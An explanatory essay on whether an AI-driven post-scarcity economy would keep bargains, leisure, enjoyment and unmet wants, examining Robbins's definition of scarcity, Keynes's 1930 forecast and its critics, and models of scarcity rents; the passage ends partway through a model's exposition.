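# Post-scarcity and whether optimisation can remove slack, leisure and future opportunity from society

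## What is claimed, and the economics needed to judge it

Post-scarcity means that most goods need so little labour and other resources that nearly everyone can have them. The idea is old, but progress in artificial intelligence has brought it back into economic debate. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* lists "radical abundance" and "no scarcity" among the boldest promises about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people do. People who take such promises seriously disagree about what daily life would be like, including whether an economy that wastes nothing would leave people any bargains, free time, pleasure or things still to want.

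In a hypothetical town of ten thousand people, machines do nearly all the work. They grow the food, repair the houses, drive the buses and keep the accounts, each at the lowest known cost, and engineers keep looking for waste to remove. When a resident walks into a shop, is anything on the shelf worth more to her than its price? Does she have the afternoon free, and does she enjoy it? Is there anything she wants but does not yet have?

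The town is a limiting case, well beyond what most economists forecast for the near future. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. Even on the most extreme path, AI does a little under half of today's cognitive work, and labour still receives 45 percent of income, down from 60 percent.

### Four claims in one

One position answers yes to every question about the town. Call it the persistence claim: optimisation cannot remove affordability margins, leisure, enjoyment and unmet aspiration from society. Optimisation here means choosing the best available option by a stated objective, within stated constraints. The persistence claim is a reconstruction from several writers, each of whom defends a part of it, and it is really four claims:

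1. However efficient production becomes, buyers will go on paying less for many things than the most they would have paid. That difference is the affordability margin, which economists call consumer surplus.
2. People will have leisure, meaning time that is neither paid work nor necessary unpaid work.
3. People will go on enjoying what they have and do.
4. People will still want things they do not have, and will have some opportunity to pursue them.

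The claim about affordability margins applies ordinary price theory to an automated economy. The best-known precursor of the claim about leisure is John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour week. The economist Alex Tabarrok is a current defender of the leisure claim. In an interview for *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that work now takes up about 10 percent of a person's life and said that a fall to 5 percent over fifty years would be welcome.

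On enjoyment, the economist Ed Cornforth is interviewed in *Exploring Post-Scarcity*, from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). Cornforth worries that markets spoil some of what they sell, especially friendship and self-worth, but grants that music is no less beautiful because the audience bought tickets. On unmet aspiration, Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects people whose basic needs are met to spend a growing share of their money on goods they value partly because a particular human provides them.

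One of these claims can be true while another is false. A resident who works sixty hours a week and buys very cheap food has an affordability margin but hardly any leisure. Someone with endless free time may be bored. The claims about enjoyment and aspiration are even in some tension, since a person so content that she wanted nothing more would strongly support the first and be a counterexample to the second.

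The persistence claim has two very different kinds of opponent. Some argue that competition between firms, workers or states eventually uses up every surplus, because whoever keeps something in reserve loses to a rival who does not. Others argue that abundance would change people and their institutions so much that present society and the categories that describe it would become unrecognisable.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

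When someone says that optimisation "cannot" remove leisure or bargains, the word may have any of three strengths.

The strongest claim that the outcome is impossible is that it contradicts the meaning of the words. A buyer who is free to walk away never pays more than the most she would pay, so her affordability margin cannot be negative. But the margin can be zero without contradiction, and an opponent needs only that.

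In a weaker, economic sense of "cannot", an outcome is conceivable, but the way people respond to prices and incentives prevents it. Suppose a bakery charges four dollars for a loaf that costs one dollar to make. A rival can open next door and charge two, and customers who would have paid four keep the difference. This protects customers only while rivals can enter the market and customers can find them.

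The weakest is institutional, where only certain laws, customs or patterns of ownership prevent the outcome. For example, in Tabarrok's comparison, as Lichtenberg reports it, an economy with 40 percent unemployment uses the same total working hours as one with a three-day week, since 60 percent of people work full hours in the first and everyone works 60 percent of full hours in the second. The technology could be identical in both. Whether the town's residents experience their spare hours as a long weekend or as joblessness depends on who has a claim to the output and how the town shares out the remaining work.

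An argument that establishes the weaker version of a claim does not establish a stronger version. If leisure survives because the law caps the working week, that is useful to know, but it gives people in a society without such a law no reason to expect their leisure to survive.

### Objectives, scarcity and cost

CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit of a free online textbook, explains how economists study choices. They first define what the decision-maker wants (the objective) and the limits on what she can do (the constraints), then work out which feasible action is best. Efficiency is always relative to both the objective and the constraints, so "the engineers remove all waste" means little until somebody has said what counts as waste.

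Two examples from the AI debate show that optimisation can fill spare time with work or expand leisure, depending on the objective. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that he could now get twenty hours of work done. If the objective is output, the hours saved go to more work. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, by Korinek and Juelfs, asks how a society should allocate both work and income as machines earn more and human labour loses value. It proposes phasing work out, beginning with the people who produce least at work and like it least.

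Scarcity has a narrower meaning in economics than in conversation. A resource is scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another use of it. The standard statement of this idea is in Lionel Robbins's *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), which defines economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson's *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* (2004) says this is still the most widely used definition of the subject.

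Robbins reached his definition of economics by thinking about one isolated man who divides his day between producing things and resting. The man has to choose because three conditions hold. He wants both goods and rest, he has too little of either to satisfy him, and he can spend each hour on either but not both. If any condition is missing, there is nothing to economise. Air is useful but so plentiful that nobody has to give up anything else to breathe it. Manna from heaven may have been scarce, but if the people who gathered it could neither trade nor store it, they had no decision to make.

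Scarcity in this sense is a relation between wants and means, not a particular quantity of goods. Bread could become as plentiful as air in the automated town, but the day would still have twenty-four hours. A resident who wanted to become both a philosopher and a mathematician (Robbins's example) would probably have to give up part of one ambition for the other. So a promise of "no scarcity", taken literally, fails for anyone whose life is too short for everything they want to do.

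That is not quite true by definition. Robbins called scarcity "almost ubiquitous" and allowed that creatures might exist whose wants were so few that every good was free to them. Humans happen not to be such creatures. A change of tastes alone would not end scarcity. Robbins imagined a preacher converting a community of pleasure-seekers to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and the same economic analysis still applies.

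The opportunity cost of a choice is what a person gives up by making it. Henderson's *Opportunity Cost* gives the example of someone who goes to the cinema when the next-best choice was to stay at home with a book. The film costs the ticket price plus the lost pleasure of reading. If the town makes cinema tickets free, the person still gives up the pleasure of reading. Much loose talk about abundance treats things with no price as if they had no cost.

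Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers* works through an imaginary car maker that pays $80,000 a day for its factory whatever it produces, and a further $14,400 for each car. The marginal cost is therefore $14,400 at every level of output. The average cost is higher, because each car also has to carry a share of the factory:

average cost = $14,400 + $80,000 ÷ (cars per day)

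Now suppose that machines in the town bring the marginal cost down to nothing and leave the cost of the factory alone.

| Cars per day | Average cost, at $14,400 a car | Average cost, at $0 a car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $22,400 | $8,000 |
| 30 | $17,067 | $2,667 |
| 50 | $16,000 | $1,600 |

Cars become far cheaper but not free. A firm that sold each car at its marginal cost would lose $80,000 a day in either column, so buyers have to pay more than marginal cost, or somebody else has to pay for the factory. Cheap cars also don't determine how well off people are overall, since people may have to spend what they save on things that machines cannot make more of. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI automation, makes a version of this point, arguing that low marginal cost alone does not establish abundance.

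### Efficiency does not fix the length of the working week

When economists call a whole economy efficient, they usually mean Pareto efficient, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* illustrates this with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between a harmless method of pest control and a pesticide that damages the other's crop. Each scores 3 if both use the harmless method and 2 if both use the pesticide. If only one uses the pesticide, he scores 4 and the other scores 1. It is inefficient for both to use the pesticide, because both would prefer 3 to 2. The other three outcomes are efficient, even the two lopsided ones, because switching from any of them to another outcome would leave at least one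 farmer worse off. By the same test, an economy in which some people overeat while others starve can be Pareto efficient, as long as the overeaters get at least a little enjoyment from everything they eat.

The test also can't be used to predict working hours. In another example from CORE Econ, a worker who earns $15 an hour for forty hours, or $600 a week, is offered $90 an hour and a free choice of hours. She can work 6 hours and 40 minutes a week for her old income, stay at forty hours and earn $3,600, or choose anything in between. Economic theory does not predict her choice. A higher wage makes her richer, so she can afford more free time, but it also raises the opportunity cost of each free hour. Econlib, an online economics library, credits Robbins with showing in some of the earliest work on the subject that the net effect on hours is ambiguous.

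Two automated towns with the same machines can both be Pareto efficient even if everybody in one works less than seven hours a week and everybody in the other works forty. If the first town prefers free time and the second prefers goods, switching to the other town's hours would leave people worse off by their own standards.

Ownership can also produce the difference. Suppose one family owns all the machines, which could easily feed the whole town, and everyone else works forty hours a week as the family's cooks, gardeners and musicians. Cutting their hours at the same weekly pay would leave the family worse off. Cutting their pay along with their hours would hurt residents who need the money. If no other bargain would help someone without hurting anyone else, this town is efficient too, even though most of its people work full time.

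Long hours can also be plain waste. Competitive markets lead to an efficient allocation when each trader cares only about her own goods, a condition that the University of Toronto's *Pareto efficiency* states. The condition fails if residents work late mainly to outdo their neighbours, and all of them might then prefer a general cut in hours that none would make alone.

Real economies with similar levels of pay differ a great deal in hours worked. In 2020, according to CORE Econ, the average American employee worked 1,767 hours and the average Dutch employee 1,399, a gap of more than nine forty-hour weeks, although disposable income per hour worked was fairly close, at about $31 and $28. South Koreans worked 1,908 hours and Slovaks 1,572, for almost the same hourly income of about $14. These figures suggest that a wide range of working hours is possible at a given level of productivity, though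 they don't prove that any of the four economies is efficient.

The textbook's model attributes the gaps in working hours to different preferences, but CORE Econ cautions that the data do not reveal whether workers chose their hours. Cornforth, in the NIESR interview, doubts that the lowest-paid could act on a preference for more leisure. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026), a blog essay based on US national accounts, reports that an hour of work in American business produces two and a half times what it did in 1973, yet hours worked per head were 10 percent higher in 2024. Stella estimates that productivity growth could have freed twenty-four hours of a forty-hour week, but the gains from eighteen of those hours never reached ordinary pay, so most workers could not exchange them for free time.

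## Keynes's 1930 essay on his grandchildren's living standards

John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in October 1930, as the Great Depression was setting in. It began in 1928 as a talk to a student society at Winchester, an English boys' school, and Keynes revised it for several later audiences. He asked what economic life would be like in a hundred years. In *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), Pecchi and Piga collected responses from sixteen economists, most of whom thought he was right about growth but wrong about what people would do with it.

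Keynes was optimistic even though the British economy was weak. Lee Ohanian, one of the sixteen, estimates that British output per person in 1930 was more than 20 percent below its pre-war trend. Keynes told his readers that they were suffering from "growing-pains", not old age.

### From compound growth to the end of the economic problem

Keynes predicted that compound growth in capital and technical knowledge would, within a century, raise living standards in the "progressive countries" (he had Europe and the United States in mind) to between four and eight times their 1930 level.

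Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above" others. He granted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and then to prefer spending their energy on non-economic purposes. He concluded that the economic problem was not "the permanent problem of the human race".

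Keynes used "the economic problem" to mean the struggle for subsistence. Under the definition of economics that Robbins published two years later, someone who escapes that struggle still has to economise on her time. Keynes partly agreed, since he thought the lasting problem would be how to use leisure "to live wisely and agreeably and well", but he didn't count that as economics.

Keynes's forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The pace of progress would also depend on people's willingness to leave scientific matters to science and on how much of its output society invested. He thought investment would take care of itself if the rest went well.

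In the short run, Keynes expected trouble from "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered it a "temporary phase of maladjustment". Michele Boldrin and David Levine object that this diagnosis fitted Britain badly. British income per person had not grown between 1913 and 1930, so excessive labour-saving progress is unlikely to have caused the slump. Keynes's long-run argument doesn't depend on this diagnosis, however.

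Keynes thought the habit of working was so deep that "for many ages to come" everybody would need to do some work to be content. He therefore proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, reads that phrase as a sign that Keynes did not expect fifteen hours to be the general norm by 2030. This reading is fair, but critics who treat short hours as part of the forecast also have some basis, because Keynes said that the economic problem might be solved, or at least within sight of solution, within a century.

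Keynes also expected morals to change. Once the accumulation of wealth mattered less, people would stop admiring the love of money for its own sake, which he called "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". They would also drop the unjust customs they had tolerated to encourage saving. Some people would still "blindly pursue wealth", but the rest would no longer have to applaud them. He thought these changes had to wait at least another hundred years, because avarice would be too useful to give up before then.

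### Was he right about growth?

If income grows at a rate *g* each year, a century multiplies it by (1 + *g*)¹⁰⁰. For a fourfold rise, *g* has to be about 1.4 percent, and for an eightfold rise about 2.1 percent. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over such a long period:

| Growth per year | Multiple after 50 years | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.4% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
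| 2.1% | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 2.9% | 4.2 | 17.4 |

Keynes did not show how he got his range, but Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, finds the numbers consistent. Keynes assumed that capital would grow by 2 percent a year and technical efficiency by at least 1 percent. By the standard calculation, total output then grows by about 1.7 percent a year and is 5.4 times as large after a century. Solow doubts that capital could grow that fast for a century with such modest technical progress, because each addition to capital adds less to output than the one before. Technical progress has probably been a little faster than Keynes assumed.

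According to Benjamin Friedman, American income per head rose from $8,300 in 1929 to $44,300 in 2006, measured in 2006 dollars. That is a 5.3-fold increase over 77 years, or 2.2 percent a year. The United States had therefore passed the lower end of Keynes's range more than two decades before 2030, and growth of only 1.7 percent a year after 2006 would make the increase eightfold by then.

Britain's income per head grew less. Boldrin and Levine put it at "more than three times" its 1930s level by about the same date. Starting from exactly three times, it would have to grow 1.2 percent a year to reach four times by 2030. These figures put Britain near the bottom of Keynes's range and the United States near the top. Bibow, with data to 2023, describes the rich countries as "more than four to eight times richer" than in 1930, but does not break the figure down by country.

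Some of Keynes's admirers go further and say that he was too cautious. Fabrizio Zilibotti calculates that income per head grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year across the world between 1950 and 2000, which would multiply incomes seventeenfold in a century. That figure is an average of countries' growth rates, weighted by population. If one country's income doubles from 100 while that of an equally populous country stays at 200, Zilibotti's measure gives growth of 50 percent, although their average income has risen by only a third. He reports in a note that the world's average income grew by 2.2 percent a year, much closer to what Keynes expected.

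Growth came even though Keynes's conditions were not met. The Second World War began nine years after he published, and world population has since roughly quadrupled, from two billion to eight. After 1945, the rich countries had no major wars at home and slower population growth. Elsewhere the struggle for subsistence went on. Joseph Stiglitz noted in 2008 that about half the world's people still lived on less than two dollars a day.

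The forecast was also about an average. Friedman reports that Americans at or below the middle of the income distribution saw little income growth for most of the three decades before 2006. Jean-Paul Fitoussi points out that if every income rises eightfold, so does every gap between incomes. Solow calls Keynes's lack of interest in distribution "a serious flaw". Bibow replies that Keynes named inequality as one of capitalism's two great faults in his *General Theory* of 1936, and that nobody could have forecast the political choices that shape it. That may clear Keynes of indifference, but an eightfold rise in the average still does not mean that any particular household can meet its needs.

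### Do absolute needs stay satisfied?

The argument depends heavily on satiation, the point at which more of a good adds nothing to a person's satisfaction. At first sight, some of the spending data that Axel Leijonhufvud collected look like satiation at work:

| Share of US consumer spending | 1930 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 25.7% | 13.7% |
| Housing | 16% | 15% |
| Medical care | 3.4% | 15.2% |

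Leijonhufvud concludes that Keynes was roughly right about the basic needs of his day. But a falling share of spending does not show that a need has been satiated. Average income rose well over fourfold between 1930 and 2000, so Americans spent more than twice as much on food in 2000, adjusted for general inflation, even though food's share had fallen. They spent about four times as much on housing and roughly twenty times as much on medical care.

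Health is the hardest case for Keynes. A sick person wants treatment whether or not her neighbours can get it, so by his definition her need is absolute. Yet the need for treatment has grown as medicine has improved. In 1930 no amount of money would have bought a course of penicillin, and each later advance has given patients something more to want. Keynes was wrong to assume that a need has a fixed limit if it doesn't depend on what other people have.

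The need for education is partly absolute and partly relative. Learning to read is useful however well other people read. But parents also want a good school, and Robert Frank argues that "good" here inescapably means better than others. However much families spend, half of all children must attend schools in the bottom half. Since better schools tend to be where houses cost more, this competition pushes up what parents feel they have to spend on housing. Even if every family had a warm, dry house, parents would still compete for a place in the right neighbourhood.

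Frank argues more broadly that Keynes's two classes leave out most of what people want. A friend once told him that he had bought a Lexus for its quality and did not care what his neighbours drove. Frank believed him, but asked how drivers in 1935 would have reacted to the car the friend had just replaced. The friend said it would have amazed them. He was judging quality against the other cars around him, without wanting to outdo anybody. Such a want depends on what others have, so it is not absolute, but it also lacks the aim of superiority that defines Keynes's relative wants.

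People also compare the present with their own past. Friedman follows Adam Smith in arguing that they get used to whatever they have and then hope for something better. Growth keeps producing new things to want, such as washing machines and air conditioners, and some become so ordinary that going without them counts as poverty. Fitoussi would define absolute needs as whatever a person must have to be included in society, so these needs depend on time and place.

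Bibow defends Keynes by reading "relative needs" broadly, to cover everything beyond the basics. The wish not to fall behind then counts as a relative need, just like the wish to be ahead, and so do Frank's examples. The problem is that this reading moves many needs from the class that people can satisfy to the class that "may indeed be insatiable". Bibow also concedes that the accepted standard for basic needs rises to some extent.

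Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward take a middle position in *How Much Is Enough?* (2012). They agree with Keynes that a person can have enough for a good life, but they don't expect wants to stop there on their own, especially in an economy that strongly stimulates them. They think a society has to decide what its wealth is for, and they treat "enough" as an ethical standard that people can exceed without noticing.

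A weaker version of Keynes's premise still holds. Most people in rich countries can now satisfy most of the needs that a person in 1930 would have called basic. They don't regard the economic problem as solved, because the needs they consider basic have changed.

### Would people with enough stop working?

Simple algebra shows how much the fifteen-hour week depends on satiation. A worker who earns *w* an hour, works *h* hours and spends all she earns consumes *c* = *wh*. One more hour of work is worth *w* times the extra satisfaction she gets from another unit of consumption.

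Suppose this extra satisfaction is 1/*c*, so that it halves whenever her consumption doubles but never reaches zero. One more hour of work is then worth *w*/(*wh*), or 1/*h*. The wage cancels out, so she works the same hours however high her wage rises. Now suppose instead that she wants nothing more beyond some level of consumption *c*\*. Near *c*\*, further consumption is worth almost nothing to her, and she works roughly *c*\*/*w* hours, so doubling her wage roughly halves her working time.

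Economists usually assume something like the first. Ohanian built a full model on the second, choosing the satiation level to match the fall in American working hours between 1889 and 1929. The model predicts that hours would fall by 54 percent between 1929 and 2029, compared with the fall of about 67 percent needed to reach Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Keynes's figure was therefore a reasonable guess if people were approaching satiation, but growth alone gave no reason to expect it if they were not.

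Keynes's forecast also required rapid productivity growth. For people to work a third of the hours and still have eight times the income, output per hour would have to rise 24-fold, which is 3.2 percent a year for a century. If it rose only eightfold, people working a fifteen-hour week would be less than three times as rich as in 1930.

Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes expected, and his critics disagree about why. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, whose chapter Pecchi and Piga quote at length, think he was misled by the example of the English gentlemen he knew. A gentleman lived on rents and dividends, so getting richer did not raise the opportunity cost of his free time, whereas a pay rise does raise it for a wage earner. Becker and Rayo mention reports that citizens of some Gulf states, who live largely on oil revenue, work three or four hours a day, close to what Keynes had in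 mind.

Solow considers the extreme case in which robots do all the work and wages supply almost none of society's income. People would then need income from capital to live, so he concludes that ownership of capital would have to be spread widely. Otherwise, people without capital would have free time but no income. With wide ownership, most people would be in the position of Keynes's gentlemen, and Keynes's forecast of short hours might suit them better than it suited twentieth-century wage earners.

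Other critics say that Keynes undervalued work. Richard Freeman describes workplaces as places to meet people, and says that roughly 40 to 60 percent of American workers have dated a colleague. Edmund Phelps argues that a career gives people problems to solve and a way to develop their talents, and that a very short working week would deprive them of both. Bibow points out that this is a poor argument against Keynes, since people who stay at work because they like it have found one of the non-economic purposes he hoped for. The argument counts against his estimate of working hours, but not against his belief that people can have enough.

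In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Kaushik Basu blames greed and rivalry. He argues that the rich work to keep their rank, so a fairer society will not arrive by itself as Keynes imagined. He proposes an "accordion tax", which takes from people with above-average incomes and gives to people with below-average incomes without changing anyone's rank. If incomes were 10, 50 and 90, closing half of each person's gap from the average would make them 30, 50 and 70. The rich should work just as hard as before if they care mainly about rank, but anyone who also wants the money would have less reason to.

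Bibow attributes this more to institutions than to human nature. In his account, American workers have a weak safety net and carry more debt than they might otherwise because education is expensive, and owners of concentrated wealth use their political influence to keep things that way. He cites Western Europe, where hours are shorter but productivity is similar, as evidence that Americans could have worked less. The comparison lends some support to his explanation but does not rule out others. Ohanian, for example, attributes Europe's shorter hours to higher taxes, labour-market restrictions and benefit programmes.

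Keynes allowed that relative needs might have no limit, and he never predicted that they would shrink. A common criticism mistakenly claims that he did. For example, a 2026 opinion piece from BI Norwegian Business School states that he expected status and comparison to matter less as people grew richer, and that the opposite happened. He did expect people to stop honouring the pursuit of wealth. His mistake was to leave relative needs out of the rest of his argument after acknowledging that they might be limitless.

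### Keynes and the persistence claim

Keynes is the best-known supporter of the claim that people will have leisure, but his support depends on three conditions. Growth must make free time possible, people must be satisfied enough with what they have to want it, and somebody must share out the remaining work. If wants keep growing, his economic reason for expecting leisure disappears, leaving only the institutional reason that a society could still choose shorter hours.

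Keynes would not have accepted that people are bound to go on enjoying life. He thought of the age of leisure with "dread", and he believed that most of the idle rich of his day had "failed disastrously" at it. He also described how optimisation can spoil enjoyment without taking away any goods or time. His "purposive" man cares about the distant results of what he does and never about the thing itself. Such a man "does not love his cat, but his cat's kittens", and in truth only the kittens' kittens.

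Keynes's essay gives more than enough support to the claim that unmet aspiration will persist. Insatiable relative needs would guarantee that some people always want something they lack, though Keynes had little respect for such wants. He had more respect for the ambition to live well, which he thought would occupy people permanently. But he denied that everyone must always want more goods.

Keynes says almost nothing about affordability margins, because his argument is about incomes and needs and hardly mentions prices. A household with money left over after meeting its absolute needs is comfortable, but a seller may or may not be able to charge it the full value of the next thing it buys.

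Keynes is closer to the persistence claim's opponents on how much abundance would change. He expected it to be the greatest change ever in the material conditions of human life, and to turn some of the economic virtues of his time back into vices. But he thought the change would be gradual, as more and more people stopped having to worry about money. He expected leisure and enjoyment to matter more to these people than they had to their grandparents.

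## What post-scarcity means, and why cheap goods are not enough for it

Keynes did not call his future "post-scarcity", but a society in which everyone can satisfy their absolute needs is one of four things that people now mean by the word:

1. Strict post-scarcity: people can have everything they want at zero price.
2. Basic-needs post-scarcity: everyone has enough food, shelter, medical care and other necessities, whatever these cost to provide.
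3. Cheap production: most goods cost almost nothing to make.
4. Expenditure abundance: making as much of the cheap goods as people want takes a vanishing share of society's resources.

The everyday definition combines cheap production with an assumption that nearly everyone will get the goods.

Cheap production does not guarantee expenditure abundance, because people usually buy more of a good when its price falls. If a good costs a tenth as much to make and people then buy ten times as much of it, producing it takes the same total resources as before.

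### Water, music, land and computing power

Few goods pass all four tests, and some pass one while clearly failing another:

| | Strict post-scarcity | Basic-needs post-scarcity | Cheap production | Expenditure abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water | No | Mostly, in rich countries | Yes, where there are pipes | Nearly, for household use |
| Streamed music | No | Not a basic need | Yes, for each extra play | Unclear |
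| City-centre land | No | Not a basic need | No | No |
| Computing power | No | Not a basic need | Yes, for each calculation | No |

Tap water comes closest to being post-scarce. In a city with good pipes, a glass of water costs well under a penny, and nobody drinks ten times as much because it is cheap. But households still pay for water, many people in poor countries have no safe supply, and farmers in dry regions would use far more if they could get it.

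A streaming service can play a song one more time for almost nothing, yet spending on music has grown. According to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026), the recorded-music industry's revenue fell to a low of $13.1 billion in 2014 and passed $30 billion for the first time in 2025. Much of this money goes to the owners of recordings rather than to delivering songs. Revenue therefore overstates the resources that music uses, and we cannot use it to tell whether music meets the test of expenditure abundance.

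Nobody can make more land in the middle of a city. Taller buildings add floor space, but they cost more per floor. A society where central land is expensive could still have basic-needs post-scarcity, because it could house everyone decently somewhere else.

The cost of a given calculation has fallen for decades, while total spending on computing has risen sharply. Bregman writes in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are spending three times the cost of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, on AI infrastructure in 2026. Some of this is investment for future demand, so it does not measure present use, but it is hard to describe spending on this scale as a vanishingly small share of resources.

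Of the four kinds of post-scarcity, only the strict kind would contradict the claim that people will always have unmet aspirations, and none of these goods is close to being post-scarce in that sense.

### From More's *Utopia* to the replicator

*Necessity and Freedom*, a chapter of Benanav's 2020 book on automation, traces the hope of escaping scarcity to Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516, long before industrial machinery. More's islanders abolish money and private property and share the necessary work, so that everyone has time to cultivate their mind. In 1840 the French writer Étienne Cabet added advanced machinery to More's scheme. Benanav argues that neither scheme needed full automation, because both relied on people to divide the remaining work fairly.

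Karl Marx gave machines a larger role in the "Fragment on Machines", a passage he wrote in 1858 that appears in the English edition of his *Grundrisse* (1973). He expected production to depend less and less on hours worked and more and more on science, until the worker was only a "watchman and regulator" beside the machines. Society could then reduce necessary labour to a minimum, and everyone could use the freed time to develop artistically and scientifically. But Marx did not expect capitalism to give workers this time. In his view, a capitalist installs machinery so that workers need less of the day to produce their own keep and spend more of it producing for him.

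The American anarchist Murray Bookchin thought that machines able to make other machines had brought humanity close to a post-scarcity society. But in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), he considered it as absurd to define post-scarcity as a large quantity of goods as to define a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals. He counted the social relations that make people insecure, such as class hierarchy, as part of scarcity, so a society that met everyone's basic needs but kept its hierarchy would not be post-scarcity by his standard.

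More recent writers often have in mind the replicator from *Star Trek*, a machine that copies any object on demand. Frase (2010), in *Anti-Star Trek*, imagined a society that has replicators and unlimited free energy but still runs on profit. Production costs nothing there, but intellectual property law keeps prices above zero. Anyone who wants a replicator has to buy a licence, and anyone who wants a cup of Earl Grey tea from it has to pay the company that owns the pattern.

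Frase saw a weakness in this arrangement. People need money for the licence fees, but they can't earn it by making things because the replicators have taken over physical production. Some could work as designers, lawyers, marketers or guards, though machines might eventually do much of that work too. The owners as a group would then have to give their customers an income, but each owner would prefer the others to pay for it. In his later book *Four Futures* (2016), Frase called the combination of abundance and hierarchy "rentism".

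### Does a price mean scarcity?

Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the scenarios for 2030 described earlier, thinks the word "post-scarcity" is misleading. In a lecture on the economics of advanced AI, he pointed out that economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, however cheap it is. He expects resources to keep positive prices even if AI makes society enormously richer. He does not mind "post-scarcity" as a term for a much wealthier economy, but he would prefer "material abundance".

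Korinek supports this with a thought experiment. People in 1800 would have found it inconceivable that their descendants would be twenty times richer two centuries later. Living standards in advanced countries have risen by about that much, but many people there do not feel they have left scarcity behind. Things still have prices, and people's comfort depends on their incomes relative to those prices.

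A positive price is a useful sign of scarcity, but it is not quite the same as scarcity in Robbins's sense, in which one use rules out another. Streaming services charge for songs even though one more listener takes nothing away from anyone else. Drivers on a toll-free road at rush hour delay each other without paying to use it. Korinek's argument is a strong objection to strict post-scarcity, but it does not apply to basic-needs post-scarcity, which is compatible with any number of positive prices as long as everyone can afford the necessities.

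Korinek also argues that the most valuable thing in an economy is whatever limits production. For most of history that was land, and since the Industrial Revolution it has been human labour. He is unsure what the next bottleneck would be if AI removed the shortage of labour, but suggests energy or certain minerals. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, also expects land, energy, physical resources and human time to remain limited even if AI makes knowledge and design very cheap. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, adds attention to this list, citing Herbert Simon's remark that information consumes its recipients' attention.

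Whoever owns the next bottleneck could collect a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot expand. These rents could still be very high in a town where food and clothing are nearly free.

### Where the savings go

Song Zichen's September 2026 model, in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows when automation raises scarcity rents and when it does not. The model economy has three goods:

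- An automated good, which machines make out of the general resource. People buy a total quantity *X* at a price of *q* per unit.
- A fixed-supply good, such as central land. The total supply is *S* and the price is *p* per unit.
- A general resource, which people can either consume directly or supply to the machines. Electricity is a rough analogy. The total amount is *M*, and the model measures every other price in units of this resource, so its own price is 1.

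If one unit of the general resource makes *A* units of the automated good, competition pushes the good's price down to *q* = 1/*A*. Better technology raises *A* and so lowers *q*.

Now consider one person who consumes an amount *s* of the fixed good and *z* of the general resource. She gets satisfaction β log *s* from the first and γ log *z* from the second, where β and γ measure how much she cares about each. With these logarithmic preferences, one more unit of the fixed good adds β/*s* to her satisfaction, and one more unit of the general resource adds γ/*z*. She has divided her money as well as she can when the last bit of spending adds the same satisfaction either way:

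β/(*ps*) = γ/*z*, which means that *ps* = (β/γ)*z*

Suppose everyone has the same β and γ, and add this equation up over the whole population. The left side becomes *pS*, total spending on the fixed good. The right side becomes β/γ times the amount of the general resource that people consume directly. The machines use *qX* of the general resource, so people consume the remaining *M* − *qX*. Therefore:

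*pS* = (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*)

The left side is also the total scarcity rent, because the owners of the fixed good earn whatever its users spend on it. This rent rises when spending on automated goods falls, and vice versa.

As an example, let β = γ, *M* = 100 and *S* = 10. People start by buying 60 automated goods at a price of 1, and then technology makes these goods ten times cheaper. The effect on the price of the fixed good depends on how much more people buy:

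| | Price of automated good (*q*) | Quantity (*X*) | Spending on it (*qX*) | Left over (*M* − *qX*) | Price of fixed good (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Demand grows a little | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| Demand grows tenfold | 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Demand grows even more | 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 20 | 2 |

If spending on automated goods falls from 60 to 20, the price of the fixed good doubles from 4 to 8. If demand grows tenfold, spending stays at 60 and the fixed good still costs 4. If demand grows more than tenfold, the machines take resources people would otherwise have consumed, and the fixed good becomes cheaper.

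In this example, the price approaches 10 as spending on automated goods approaches zero, but it can never go above 10. Expenditure abundance in the model therefore coincides with the highest possible scarcity rents, though these rents stay bounded when measured in the general resource. The fixed good becomes much more expensive relative to automated goods. In the second row of the table, one unit costs as much as 80 automated goods, compared with 4 before.

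Song also derives a test of which outcome to expect when everyone has the same tastes and wealth. The test uses ρ, the relative curvature of people's preferences for the automated good. When a person consumes 1 percent more of the good, her satisfaction from one more unit falls by about ρ percent.

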